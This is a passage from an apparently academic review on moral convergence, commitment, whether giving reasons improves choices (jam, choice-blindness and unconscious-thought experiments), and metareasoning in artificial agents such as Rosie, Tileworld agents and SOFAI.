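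This leaves the disagreement unresolved, because a machine could freely question its goal and still decide that paperclips seem most worth making. Campolo thinks this machine would have to be ignorant of something, such as what suffering feels like, the possibility that it is wrong about paperclips, or how to change its own behaviour. Someone who accepts Bostrom's thesis will say that the machine could know all this and not care.

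His reply to the thought that nothing matters at all is a wager. Suppose an agent gives a probability of *p* to the view that suffering matters, in which case reducing it has a value of *v*, and a probability of 1 − *p* to the view that nothing does. The expected value of reducing suffering is

*p* × *v* + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *pv*,

which is above zero however small *p* is. The agent should therefore act as if suffering matters, even if it thinks that this is probably false.

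The wager works less well against the paperclip machine, which also gives some probability *q* to the view that paperclips matter, with a value of *w*, and so has to compare *pv* with *qw*. Campolo accepts that an equally convincing rival would spoil the wager, but he doesn't think there is one. He argues that anyone who has been in pain knows that it feels bad, and that nothing as evident supports paperclips. That is a good argument for a creature that feels pain. He suggests that an agent that feels nothing could build a trustworthy agent that does feel and ask it for a report. But the report would describe how pain feels to another agent, and the first agent still wouldn't know whether it should care about that.

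Philosophers had a similar argument about people in the 1990s. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith claimed that fully rational agents would converge on the same desires, and that there would be no reasons for action unless they did. Smith's fully rational agent has all relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and deliberates correctly. Correct deliberation includes imagining the options properly, being free of depression and apathy, and caring whether one's desires are coherent and justified. This definition doesn't specify what the agent must want, so convergence wouldn't be true simply by definition.

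Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, rejects both claims. He doubts that every rational person would prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla. Smith's answer to such cases was to treat tastes as part of a person's circumstances. Ines likes pistachio and her sister may not, but both can agree that anyone who likes pistachio has a reason to order it.

Sobel grants that this deals with tastes, but not with what the philosopher Allan Gibbard calls ideals. Gibbard dislikes spinach but would be willing to eat it if he came to like it. He is also against cruelty, and he wants himself not to be cruel even if he came to want to be. For Smith's agents to converge fully, they would have to agree on which of their preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and then share all their ideals. That is more than moral agreement, since some people want themselves to dress fashionably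 even when they don't feel like it, and may not think that anyone else has to.

If rational agents did not converge, Smith's view would also imply that Ines has no reason to avoid pain, or to order a flavour she likes instead of one that disgusts her. Sobel finds this difficult to take seriously. It is hard to see why Ines's reason to order pistachio should depend on what every other rational agent wants.

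Campolo needs much less agreement than Smith. His agents can differ about ice cream, clothes and a good deal of ethics, as long as they agree that reducing suffering is among the things most worth doing. Sobel's point about ideals therefore does little to weaken Campolo's argument, but Sobel's point about evidence weakens it more. Smith had argued that moral argument tends to bring people to agree. Sobel replies that much of this agreement came from arguments with faulty facts or logic, from religious authority, and from speakers whose listeners were in no position to object. Many of those who came to agree also already shared a moral vocabulary and upbringing. Smith needed a series of cases in which people from radically different cultures came to agree because of facts and good reasoning.

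The evidence for step 5 falls short of this too. Campolo reports that when he asks language models to reason about what matters, they reject the view that nothing does and usually name suffering and wellbeing. He got similar answers from some models without the usual safety training. But all of them had learned from human writing, so they share people's moral vocabulary, much as Smith's disputants shared each other's. Campolo acknowledges this problem and proposes training a model on text without moral philosophy or politics, teaching it to reason on non-ethical problems, and then asking it what matters. This would be a better test, although a model could still learn a lot about what people care about from novels and cooking forums.

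Campolo also says that step 5 is worth exploring even without much confidence in it, because it might reveal ways of designing moral agents that people would otherwise overlook. This is a good reason to run the experiment, but it doesn't make the result more likely.

### Commitment and conformity

An agent that regularly reduces suffering or keeps its promises may be committed to doing so, or it may only be conforming. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, proposes telling the two apart by how the agent behaves when conditions change. An agent can comply with a norm it isn't committed to, as Ines would have done if the kiosk had sold out of chocolate before she could break her promise. It can also break a norm it is committed to, and may then deserve blame. On this account, an agent that breaks a norm it was never committed to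 is incompetent rather than blameworthy.

Fleig-Goldstein's test is for what he calls meta-reflection, the capacity to keep doing as well as one's limits allow when those limits change, switching strategies if necessary. The limits may be time, memory, hunger or misleading information. Despite its name, meta-reflection isn't reflection on one's own reflecting. He argues that an agent is committed to a goal if and only if it has this capacity with respect to that goal. An agent that gives up at the first difficulty has at most an aspiration, because commitment requires finding a way around each new obstacle and using each new opportunity to do better.

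Suppose the customer behind Ines is about to order the last scoop of chocolate. If Ines only follows the rule "don't order the last chocolate", she will let the customer have it. If she is committed to Farah having it, she might buy it herself and carry it to the car park.

Commitments can be stronger or weaker. Fleig-Goldstein describes one vegan who eats meat when she is very hungry and there is nothing else, or out of politeness, another who gives in only when starving on a desert island, and a third who would rather die there. If *B*(*a*) is the set of conditions under which agent *a* fails to keep the commitment, then *a* is more committed than *b* when *B*(*a*) is a proper subset of *B*(*b*), meaning that *b* fails in every case where *a* does and in some others. Some pairs can't be ranked this way, such as someone who lapses only when the restaurant has nothing else and someone who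 lapses only out of politeness.

A person might also eat meat on the island because her norm has an exception for survival. Fleig-Goldstein says that a drug that strengthened determination might stop a vegan who thinks eating meat there is wrong from giving in. It would make no difference to the person whose norm allows it, because she hasn't failed to follow her norm.

He applies the same test to language models. GPT-3 would often back down when a user insisted that 3 + 3 was 7, while GPT-4 kept answering 6, which he counts as a limited commitment to getting sums right. He also sees a limited commitment in a dog that resists tempting food on the table. He even accepts that a toaster would be committed to making toast if it could work unplugged, fetch bread from the bread box, and order more online when the box was empty. These commitments are too weak or too narrow to make the model, the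 dog or the toaster responsible for anything.

So a wanton can have commitments. A mammal that finds a new way to the food each time somebody blocks the old one is to some degree committed to reaching it, though it has no view about whether hunger should move it. Fleig-Goldstein also quotes the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami, who holds that being committed includes being ready to criticise oneself, or accept criticism, after a failure. The toaster corrects its failures without doing either. Fleig-Goldstein answers a related objection, about apologies, by saying that an agent needs meta-reflection to recognise a mistake as a mistake. That may be true, but it would make meta-reflection necessary for self-criticism, not sufficient.

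On his account, people with ulterior motives can also have commitments. Someone who recycles only to seem virtuous and so deceive others, he says, still has a limited commitment to recycling, which serves a larger commitment to deceiving people. Suppose Ines keeps her promises to Farah only because she hopes to borrow money from her. She might go to just as much trouble over the chocolate as a loyal friend would. Her behaviour would reveal her motive only once she had the loan, but she could have said on the Saturday, if she were honest with herself, which desire she wanted to be acting on.

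## Experiments on giving reasons for a choice of jam

Suppose Ines tastes five strawberry jams and wants to buy one. She can take the one she likes best, or she can first work out why she likes it. Working it out might help her in any of three ways. She might be more satisfied with the jar over the following month. She might judge the jams more accurately, if there is a standard for jam outside her own taste. Or she might choose a jam that better fits her values, such as one with less sugar if she wants to eat less of it. She could get some of these benefits without the others. For example, she might soon tire of a low-sugar jam that experts admire.

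### Rating jams with and without reasons

The best-known experiment on this question, reported in Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991), measured accuracy by comparing 49 college students' opinions of strawberry jams with those of experts. The experts were seven trained tasters who had scored 45 jams on 16 characteristics, such as sweetness and aroma, for the magazine *Consumer Reports*. Wilson and Schooler bought the jams ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th to give the students a wide range of quality, according to *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*, Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel's guide to repeating the experiment.

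Each student tasted all five jams. Half were told to analyse why they felt as they did about each jam, and after the tasting they wrote down their reasons for liking or disliking each one, then threw the list away. The other students wrote about why they had chosen their college major. A second experimenter, who didn't know which group a student was in, then asked each student to rate the jams from 1 to 9.

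The measure of accuracy was a rank correlation between each student and the experts. It is 1 if they put the jams in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders. For five jams without ties, it is

*ρ* = 1 − Σ*d*²/20,

where *d* is the difference between the student's rank for a jam and the experts' rank. Two invented students show what different values look like:

| Experts' rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Σ*d*² | *ρ* |
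|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First student's rank | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 0.6 |
| Second student's rank | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 18 | 0.1 |

The real students who had not analysed their reasons gave ratings that had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings, rather like those of the first invented student. For students who had analysed their reasons, the average correlation was 0.11, which was not significantly different from zero.

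Wilson and Schooler found something similar when 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups agreed less with expert opinion than students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler suggest that looking for reasons draws people's attention to the wrong criteria. If lumps are easier to describe than flavour, for example, Ines may mark down a delicious jam for being lumpy. Evaluating every attribute instead makes the options seem more alike.

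The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks doubt some of the conclusions people have drawn from the jam experiment. In *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, they point out that the students' ratings closely matched the reasons they had just written. So these students knew what their ratings were based on, unless they were only trying to look consistent. A wish to look consistent seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the lists were already in the bin and the second experimenter had never seen them.

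Newell and Shanks also note that most students wrote their reasons only after tasting all five jams, when they may have begun to forget or confuse the tastes. In an early version of the experiment, five people gave their reasons straight after each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, but five people are too few for a firm conclusion.

A later experiment by the psychologist Nalini Ambady, which Newell and Shanks describe, makes delay alone a less likely explanation. People watched short clips of college teachers and rated how effective they were. Ambady compared these ratings with those of students the teachers had taught for a whole semester. One group rated each teacher at once, another counted backwards from 1,000 in nines while watching, a third spent a minute after each clip listing reasons for the rating, and a fourth just waited a minute. The group that listed reasons was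 much less accurate than the other three, which did about equally well.

The opinion of people who have known a teacher for a semester is a reasonable standard for checking judgments made from a clip. An expert ranking is a weaker standard for jam, because Ines makes no mistake if she likes the jam ranked 44th. Newell and Shanks say that very few studies show that giving reasons makes people's choices objectively worse, rather than less like other people's. The jam experiment is good evidence that looking for reasons changes what people say they like, but it can't show whether the new opinion or the old one is closer to their real taste.

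### Living with the result

Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) let people choose a poster to take home and asked them three weeks later how satisfied they were with it. Those who had analysed their reasons before choosing tended to take a different type of poster from those who had not, and were less satisfied with it. The researchers' explanation is that reasons which are easy to put into words can change someone's attitude for a while, but the original feeling comes back once the poster is on the wall.

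The poster experiment is better evidence against analysing one's tastes than the jam experiment, because the standard is the person's own later opinion. Wilson and colleagues accept that an attitude formed by thinking about reasons might be better informed and less impulsive. Their case depends on the assumption that people often form satisfactory preferences when left alone, which is more plausible when they are choosing a poster than when they are choosing a pension.

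Nordgren and Dijksterhuis, in *The Devil Is in the Deliberation*, report that too much thinking also makes people's preferences less consistent. This would make sense if people based their preferences on whichever reasons came to mind, since those may differ from day to day.

But asking "why do I like this?" is only one way to deliberate. Ines could instead ask how she will feel about the jam in a month. Bulley and Schacter, in *What is deliberation, and how does it influence our decisions?*, describe deliberation as partly imagining the future, including one's own future feelings. People may book the earliest dental appointment to avoid weeks of dread. Others buy an expensive bottle of wine because they expect to regret missing out. This kind of deliberation aims directly at satisfaction, and neither the jam experiment nor the poster experiment tested it.

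### Explaining a jam one did not choose

The students in those experiments gave their reasons before they rated or chose anything. People more often explain a decision afterwards, as Ines would if Farah asked about the ice cream. *Magic at the marketplace* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2010) examines how closely such explanations depend on what people actually chose. The researchers set up a tasting stall in a Swedish supermarket and told shoppers they were consultants checking the quality of the shop's jam and tea.

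Each of the 180 shoppers compared two jams by taste and two teas by smell. For each pair, they rated both samples, said which they preferred, then took a second taste or smell and explained why they liked that sample better. In one of the two pairs, the second taste or smell was actually of the sample they had turned down.

The researchers made each jar by gluing two small containers together bottom to bottom, with a lid at each end and a paper wrapper to hide the join. One jar might have blackcurrant jam at the top and blueberry at the bottom, and the other the reverse. After a shopper tasted from a jar, an experimenter screwed the lid back on and turned the jar upside down while returning it to the table. A shopper who preferred the blackcurrant therefore got blueberry when she went back to the same jar.

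Hall and colleagues counted three kinds of response as noticing the switch:

| Response | Jam | Tea |
|---|---|---|
| Objected on trying the switched sample | 14.4% | 13.8% |
| Said at the end of the session that they had noticed | 6.2% | 6.9% |
| Said only that the taste or smell had changed, for instance that it was stronger | 12.4% | 11.5% |

By this generous count, people noticed about a third of all the switches. They noticed more when the two samples were very different, but still fewer than half even with cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. The researchers call this failure choice blindness.

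Some evidence suggests that the shoppers could tell the samples apart. An earlier group of tasters rated the similarity of the grapefruit and cinnamon-apple jams at only 4 on a scale from 1 (very different) to 10 (very similar). The shoppers themselves rated the ease of telling the samples apart at 7.3 out of 10 for jam and 8.0 for tea, and those who missed a switch gave similar ratings to those who had experienced none. The shoppers' ratings are weaker evidence because they measure confidence, not how well someone could distinguish two jams in a blind test.

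Hall and colleagues think it unlikely that shoppers noticed the switches but were too polite to say so, because they explained the trick before asking one last time whether anyone had noticed, which made it easy to say yes. Shoppers were also as confident in their choice after an undetected switch as when there was no switch. Half of the shoppers knew they would take home the product they chose, but they did not notice more switches than the others. With tea, those who expected a gift noticed 20% of switches, compared with 46% among those who did not. The researchers suspect that some shoppers who expected no gift claimed to have noticed a switch when they hadn't.

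Hall and colleagues recorded the shoppers' explanations and checked them for signs that people had noticed the switch, but they don't quote any of the explanations in their paper. Their earlier experiment with photographs gives a better idea of what people say. Participants chose which of two women's faces they found more attractive, and the experimenters sometimes handed them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed no more than 26% of these switches. Some justified their choice by a feature that only the substituted face had, such as earrings, so that feature can't have been their reason for choosing the other woman.

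These explanations support Harman's doubt that the reasons people give are the ones that led to their choices, but they do not show that people had no reasons when they chose. A shopper may have preferred the blackcurrant because it was sharper, then forgotten exactly how it tasted and assumed from the jar that she was tasting it again. She might still have been right about why she had chosen it a minute earlier, even though she was wrong about which jam she was now tasting.

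Choice blindness also doesn't show that deliberation works badly, because nobody asked the shoppers to deliberate before choosing. Ines might have noticed the switch if she had first decided that she wanted a sharp jam and tested each one for sharpness. But putting the considerations into words doesn't always help. Hall and colleagues mention another experiment, in which people made hypothetical choices between products such as laptops, using lists of each product's good and bad points. The experimenters then changed the lists extensively, and people discussed their choices without noticing the changes.

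### Leaving complex decisions to unconscious thought

If people can't reliably say why they prefer something, it might be better not to think about the question. Dijksterhuis, Bos and colleagues (2006) claimed in *On making the right choice* that conscious thought helps people choose between simple products, such as towels or oven gloves, but that they should leave complex choices, such as between houses or cars, to unconscious thought. Their theory is that people can consciously consider only a few facts at a time, but can unconsciously weigh many while doing something else.

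In the usual experiment, people see facts about several cars, one fact at a time. Some then think about the cars for a few minutes while others solve anagrams, and then everyone chooses. In one early study, 60% of those who solved anagrams chose the best car, compared with 25% of those who deliberated. With four cars to choose from, guessing would also give 25%.

"Best" here usually means having the most good features, so a cupholder may count for as much as low fuel consumption. Suppose one car's only good feature is low fuel consumption, while another has cupholders and a large boot. If Ines gives fuel consumption a weight of 5, the boot 2 and cupholders 1, the first car scores 5 and the second 3. She would be right to take the first, but the experimenters would count it as a mistake because the second has more good features.

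Newell and Shanks describe studies, including one of their own, that avoided this problem by asking people how important each attribute was to them. Most people chose the car that did best by their own importance ratings, and it made no difference whether they had deliberated, been busy with something else or chosen at once. These studies come closest to measuring how well a choice fits a person's own values.

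Other researchers had trouble repeating the original result. Acker reported in *New findings on unconscious versus conscious thought in decision making* that 98 Australian students did not clearly choose better after distraction, and found little evidence of an advantage across 17 experiments combined. Supporters of the theory replied in 2011 with a larger analysis, which suggested that the advantage was real but appeared only under certain conditions, depending on factors such as how complex the choice was and how people were distracted.

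Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015) designed a large experiment to meet those conditions, in a paper also called *On making the right choice*. Each of 399 psychology students in Amsterdam chose one of four cars and one of four apartments. Every option had 12 properties. The best option had nine good ones, two others had six, and the worst had three. The students saw the 48 facts for two and a half seconds each. Before one of the choices they did a word-search puzzle for three minutes, and before the other they thought about the options. Half of them had to think for three minutes, and the rest could think for as long as they liked.

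The students chose the best option 61.9% of the time after the puzzle and 58.2% of the time after deliberating, which is not a significant difference. The researchers also compared the hypothesis that distraction has no effect with the hypothesis that its effect is about as large as supporters had found in six earlier experiments. The data were nearly eight times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second.

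Nieuwenstein and colleagues then combined 61 comparisons from the published literature, including their own. Of these, 45 found no significant difference, 12 found a significant advantage for distraction, and 4 found one for deliberation. The average advantage for distraction was 0.15 standard deviations, but the significant results in its favour came from small studies, in which chance has more influence. Small studies with the opposite result seemed to be missing, probably because nobody had published them. Correcting for this reduced the advantage to 0.018, which is indistinguishable from zero. A separate review of medical decisions, *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (2015), also found that distraction did not significantly improve accuracy.

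So there is no good evidence that people should solve puzzles instead of thinking about which car to buy. But the students who deliberated still did no better than the others. Nieuwenstein and colleagues suggest this is because most people had already made up their minds while reading the facts. Those who could deliberate for as long as they liked stopped after 23 seconds on average, and people who chose well had thought for about as long as people who chose badly. If they are right, the experiment mostly compared two ways of spending time after a decision.

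It also made deliberation unusually hard, because the students couldn't look back at the facts. Someone buying a real car can put the facts in a table, check the ones that matter and take a test drive. Real buyers also have more reason to deliberate carefully. Bulley and Schacter suggest that scientists may have underestimated the role of deliberation by studying laboratory decisions about small sums of money, since people seem to think harder when more is at stake.

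### When people think they should follow their gut

Charles Darwin wrote out the reasons for and against marrying, and concluded that he should. Many people would find this a strange way to decide on a marriage but a sensible way to decide on a pension. In *Deciding to be authentic*, Oktar and Lombrozo (2022) investigated why. Deliberation takes effort, and people may also think gut feelings are more reliable about partners than about pensions. Oktar and Lombrozo suspected that people also want some decisions to reflect their "true self" and think intuition does this better. They ran five experiments, and registered their hypotheses and sample sizes before each.

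| Experiment | People | Kinds of decision | What it tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 654 | 12, including romance, hiring, films and investment | How far people should rely on intuition and on deliberation |
| 2 | 555 | The same 12 | What people infer about someone who follows one or the other |
| 3 | 631 | Romance, donations, investment | The same, when intuition and deliberation agree |
| 4 | 177 | Unspecified | Whether making authenticity important changes the advice |
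| 5 | 526 | Romance, donations, investment | The same, for particular kinds of decision |

In the romance version of the first experiment, people imagined meeting Alex and Taylor at a café and feeling strongly that Alex was the better match. They then imagined spending an afternoon with a relationship counsellor listing what they wanted in a partner, and Alex scored 35% on the list and Taylor 65%. Because the deliberation was already over, nobody could prefer the gut feeling just to save effort. People gave intuition a larger role in romance and in choosing songs for a party, and deliberation a larger role in investment and medical treatment. On average, they said they relied on intuition more than they should.

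The second experiment described a woman called Sarah who followed either her gut or her analysis. People generally thought her decision more authentic when she followed her gut. This difference tended to be larger for the kinds of decision in which people in the first experiment had favoured intuition, with a correlation of 0.82 across the 12 kinds. But people's views on which method was more reliable matched the first experiment's preferences even more closely, with a correlation of 0.88. People might therefore favour gut feelings in romance simply because they expect to find better partners that way.

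To separate the two explanations, the third experiment used cases where gut feeling and analysis led to the same choice. Sarah chose Alex by going with her gut, and Jane chose Sam by going with her analysis. People still judged Sarah's way of deciding more authentic in romance, but not in investment.

The fourth experiment is the best evidence that authenticity itself matters. People read that Alex faced an important decision, and that reflecting his true self in it was either extremely important to him or not important at all. When reflecting his true self mattered to him, they rated intuition 1.36 points higher on a seven-point scale as a basis for his decision. They were also less willing to have him follow advice, by 1.5 points if it came from an expert and 1.7 if it came from an artificial intelligence. Their rating of deliberation fell by only 0.33 points, which could easily be chance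 (*p* = 0.16). The pattern was the same in the fifth experiment, which tested particular kinds of decision, but with a smaller effect on intuition.

Oktar and Lombrozo measured what people think about ways of deciding, not how the decisions turn out. A decision can feel authentic and still conflict with the person's values. Suppose a recruiter takes an instant liking to one candidate because he went to her old school. Her gut feeling is her own, but she might be ashamed of it if she noticed where it came from. In Frankfurt's terms, she would not want this desire to move her, and she could find that out only by reflecting.

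Intuition also differs somewhat from choosing. Newell and Shanks quote Herbert Simon's remark that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A person who sees a clear sky, remembers that this means no rain and leaves the umbrella at home is following a routine. But someone can notice a gut feeling and treat it as one reason among others, as Ines did when she weighed her liking for chocolate against her promise. This may be why people in the fourth experiment wanted Alex to give more weight to his intuition but not to deliberate much less.

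## A robot that decides whether to think longer

Ines could decide to follow her gut about films and deliberate about her pension, but she can't sort every decision beforehand. Ordering coffee is trivial on most mornings, but not on the morning after her doctor tells her to cut down on caffeine. Deliberating also takes time, and the world may change before she finishes. An agent with limited time therefore needs a way to switch between routine and deliberation as it goes. Deciding whether to deliberate, and for how long, is called metareasoning.

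Much of the work on metareasoning comes from people who build artificial agents, because they have to specify how an agent will decide whether to think longer. *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents* (Schut and Wooldridge, 2002) gives the example of MYCIN, an early medical system that couldn't make this decision because it took no account of time. If a laboratory needed 48 hours to identify an infection, MYCIN waited for the result, although doctors often have to act on the early signs.

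### What deliberating is worth

Russell and Wefald (1991), in *Principles of Metareasoning*, treated thinking as one of the actions an agent can take. The value of thinking is the expected gain from a better decision, minus what the agent loses by using time and effort to think.

Suppose Ines sends a robot to the kiosk to get her an ice cream. Flavour A is worth 1.0 to her. Flavour B is worth either 0.9 or 1.2, with equal chance, and the robot could work out which by reviewing everything it remembers of her tastes. Without this review, it should order B, which is worth (0.9 + 1.2)/2 = 1.05 on average. If it reviews her tastes first, it will order B when B is worth 1.2 and A when B is worth 0.9, for an average of (1.2 + 1.0)/2 = 1.1. Thinking therefore adds 0.05. If the delay subtracts 0.1, the robot should order B at once.

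Later she asks the robot which of two jobs she should accept. Job A is worth 100, and job B is worth either 60 or 160, again with equal chance. Without thinking, the robot should recommend B, which is worth 110 on average. If it first works out what B is worth to her, the average rises to (160 + 100)/2 = 130. This gain of 20 is more than the 5 lost by thinking, so this time the robot should think first.

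In general, let *b* be what the agent now believes, and *U*(*a* | *b*) the expected value of option *a* given those beliefs. A piece of thinking, *c*, will change the beliefs to *b*′ with probability *P*(*b*′ | *c*). Its value is

*V*(*c*) = Σ *P*(*b*′ | *c*) · max *U*(*a* | *b*′) − max *U*(*a* | *b*) − cost(*c*),

where each maximum is over the options and the sum is over the beliefs the agent might end up with. If nothing the agent could think about has a positive value, it should stop thinking and act. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) contrasts a driver who has to avoid a sudden obstacle with somebody choosing retirement investments. The driver may have a great deal to gain from a better decision, but the cost of delay is even greater.

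High stakes don't make thinking worthwhile if it can't change the decision. If job B were worth either 110 or 160, it would beat job A in both cases, and the robot would gain nothing by finding out which.

The formula also applies to other ways of finding things out. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) weighs benefits against drawbacks in the same way for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Besides reasoning, these agents can run a tool, gather evidence or check whether an action worked, all of which take time. The robot could likewise ring Ines and ask. A positive value shows that more work is worth doing, but that work need not be deliberation, because the formula doesn't require the robot to reflect on its own reasons.

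Working out *V*(*c*) exactly can take longer than the thinking itself. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) argues that an agent with perfect metareasoning would often do worse than an agent with none, because the latter would reach the same solution with less computation. To avoid the exact calculation, Russell and Wefald simplified the problem so that their agent considers one step of thinking at a time and values each step as if it had to act immediately afterwards.

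A robot that looks only one step ahead can stop thinking too soon. Suppose a third job, C, is worth 20, plus 50 if the hours are flexible and another 50 if the work is interesting, each with an even chance. C is worth 70 on average, compared with 100 for A. Learning that the hours are flexible, or that the work is interesting, would only raise C to 95, so neither question seems worth answering on its own. But there is a one in four chance that both answers are favourable and C is worth 120. Answering both questions therefore adds 20/4 = 5 on average, so the robot should answer them if each takes time worth 1.

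### Plans as a filter

Another way to save time is to let earlier decisions limit later ones. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) describes an agent designed around this idea, which Michael Bratman had developed in his philosophy of human action. Once the agent adopts a plan, it works out how to carry the plan out and ignores most options that conflict with it. For example, someone who plans to spend all her cash at lunch can still plan to buy a book afterwards, but she needn't consider paying for it in cash.

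New options arise when the agent needs a means to something it has planned or notices a change in its surroundings. A compatibility filter checks each option against the existing plans and passes those that fit to deliberation. The agent normally ignores the rest, but a second mechanism, the filter override, contains conditions under which the agent deliberates between an incompatible option and its existing plan. It may well keep the plan. The filter has to take much less computation than deliberation, or it would save nothing. It can be crude, for instance ruling out any option that overlaps in time with what the agent already intends to do.

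Bratman and colleagues illustrate the override with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets out to fix a faulty screen and brings a new picture tube, expecting the old one to have burnt out. They describe six things that might happen when she arrives:

| What Rosie finds | Does she reconsider? | Result | Was that the right policy here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody turned the contrast off | Yes | She turns it up and saves a tube | Yes |
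| The old tube is repairable | Yes | Repair is slightly better, but deciding takes more time than it is worth | No |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Yes | She replaces it, as planned | No |
| There is a spare tube of another kind, worse than hers | No | She uses her own | Yes |
| The spare is slightly better, and comparing them would be easy | No | She uses her own | No |
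| The spare is slightly better, but comparing them would keep her from important work | No | She uses her own | Yes |

In the last case, Rosie uses the worse tube but was still right not to think about which one to use. The second and third cases resemble the robot's ice cream order, since thinking wouldn't improve the choice enough to be worth doing.

No override can get all six cases right. The more readily Rosie reconsiders, the more time she wastes and the fewer opportunities she misses. Bratman and colleagues add that an agent that reconsidered only when doing so would lead to a worthwhile change might as well make the change without deliberating. The override is therefore useful only because it is an imperfect guide to what deliberation would conclude.

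### Testing when to reconsider

Bratman and colleagues left open what should trigger the override. Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette then tested a simple rule in Tileworld, a simulated grid in which an agent earns points by filling holes that appear and disappear. Their agent reconsidered its target if a new hole was worth at least a set number of points more than the current one. David Kinny and Michael Georgeff instead had agents reconsider at fixed intervals. They found that agents that finished each plan before reconsidering did best when the world changed slowly, and agents that reconsidered at every step did best when it changed very fast.

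Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001), wanted an agent that could adjust to either kind of world. They used a simpler Tileworld, 20 squares by 20, in which the agent only had to reach a hole to score and every hole was worth the same. A "bold" agent kept to its plan until it had finished, and a "cautious" one made a new plan before every step. A third, adaptive agent used a rule based on Russell and Wefald's theory. It carried on if

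distance to its target < average distance to a square ÷ number of new holes,

and otherwise deliberated. The number of new holes was an estimate of how many had appeared since it last deliberated. Suppose the average distance is 10 steps and the agent expects 2 new holes. It carries on if its target is 3 steps away, because 3 is less than 5, and reconsiders if the target is 8 steps away.

Each simulation ran for 15,000 time steps and was repeated 25 times. When planning took no time, the adaptive agent scored best however fast the world changed. The bold agent scored higher than the cautious one in slow worlds and lower in fast ones. When planning took up to four time steps, the cautious agent's score fell most. The adaptive agent then scored about as well as the bold one while taking far fewer steps.

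Schut and Wooldridge conclude that the adaptive agent did better than agents with fixed policies. Part of its advantage may come from extra information, because they told it how quickly holes tended to appear. The agent reconsidered *more* often when planning took longer, which the researchers explain by saying that more could change in the meantime. But in the theory, the extra planning time should also count against deliberating, and the agent's rule has no term for it.

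### Cariani's cheaper test

The philosopher Fabrizio Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* (2024), argues that existing rules are either too specific to one task or too demanding. Pollack and Ringuette's rule is too specific. Suppose an agent with 95 points wants to reach 100 as soon as possible and is heading for a 10-point hole twelve steps away. If a 5-point hole opens right beside it, the agent should fill that one, but it would never consider doing so under a rule that compares points. Reconsidering at fixed intervals is also a poor approach, because the agent needs to respond to changes in the world or in itself, not to the passing of time.

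A more general rule would reopen deliberation whenever a new option was sufficiently more desirable overall than the current plan. Cariani thinks this is too demanding, because working out how desirable options are overall is the main task of deliberation, so the override would take almost as much work as deliberating.

He also objects that Schut and Wooldridge's rule leaves out obvious considerations, such as how many points each hole is worth and how close the new holes are. The complaint about points is a little unfair, because all holes in their experiment scored the same. His main criticism is that their agent only runs a basic test on its surroundings, so describing this as reasoning about reasoning adds little. He prefers Bratman's suggestion that people usually reconsider their plans, or fail to, without reflecting on whether they should. Bratman thinks this can be rational if it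 comes from habits that are reasonable to have.

Cariani's own rule uses the separate factors that make an option desirable, such as points and distance, and only those that the agent can know at almost no cost. He calls these known determinants. Let *d*ᵢ(*o*) be how well option *o* does on factor *i*, and let τᵢ be a threshold for that factor. The agent reopens deliberation if, for at least one factor,

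*d*ᵢ(new option) − *d*ᵢ(current plan) > τᵢ.

Suppose the agent is heading for a 4-point hole, its threshold for points is 2, and a 7-point hole appears in a far corner of the grid. The 3-point difference exceeds the threshold, so the agent deliberates, and it may conclude that the corner is too far away. Pollack and Ringuette's rule is the special case in which points are the only factor. The agent that needs 5 more points could also consider whether a hole gets it to 100 sooner.

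This rule takes little computation and applies generally, but how well it works depends heavily on the thresholds. A new option that is slightly better on every factor may pass none of them, even if it is clearly better overall. An agent with many factors has the opposite problem, since almost any new option will do much better on at least one. Higher thresholds would reduce the second problem but make the first worse. Cariani hasn't tested the rule, and he thinks there is an urgent need to compare it with its rivals in simulations.

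### SOFAI, an agent with fast and slow solvers

*Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes SOFAI ("Slow and Fast AI"), a design inspired by Daniel Kahneman's account of human thought as a fast, intuitive system and a slow, deliberate one. A fast solver proposes an answer from past experience. A separate metacognitive module then either accepts the answer or calls in a slow solver, which never starts by itself.

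SOFAI had to find routes through ten randomly generated grids. Each move took 4 points off its score, and reaching the goal added 10. Each grid had 18 forbidden squares and four forbidden kinds of move, with a penalty of 50 points for every violation. One move in ten could take the agent somewhere it hadn't chosen to go.

The fast solver took the move that had led to the best results before, though some versions moved at random part of the time. The slow solver compared the available moves by switching back and forth between two scores, one for how good a move was in the actual grid and one for how good it would be if nothing were forbidden.

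After each proposal from the fast solver, the module ran a quick check. It accepted the move if the route was going about as well as usual and it rated the fast solver as reliable enough, based on the solver's confidence and how often its past moves had broken no rule. Otherwise, the module checked whether there was time for the slow solver. If there was, it usually called the slow solver when the expected improvement was at least as great as the expected cost. This second check is close to Russell and Wefald's idea.

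The combination did best with a fast solver that moved at random a quarter of the time. These are averages over 500 routes in each grid:

| Agent | Time per route (milliseconds) | Points | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast solver alone | 1.3 | −453 | 12.2 |
| Slow solver alone | 235.8 | −208 | 11.5 |
| SOFAI | 69.6 | −122 | 9.4 |

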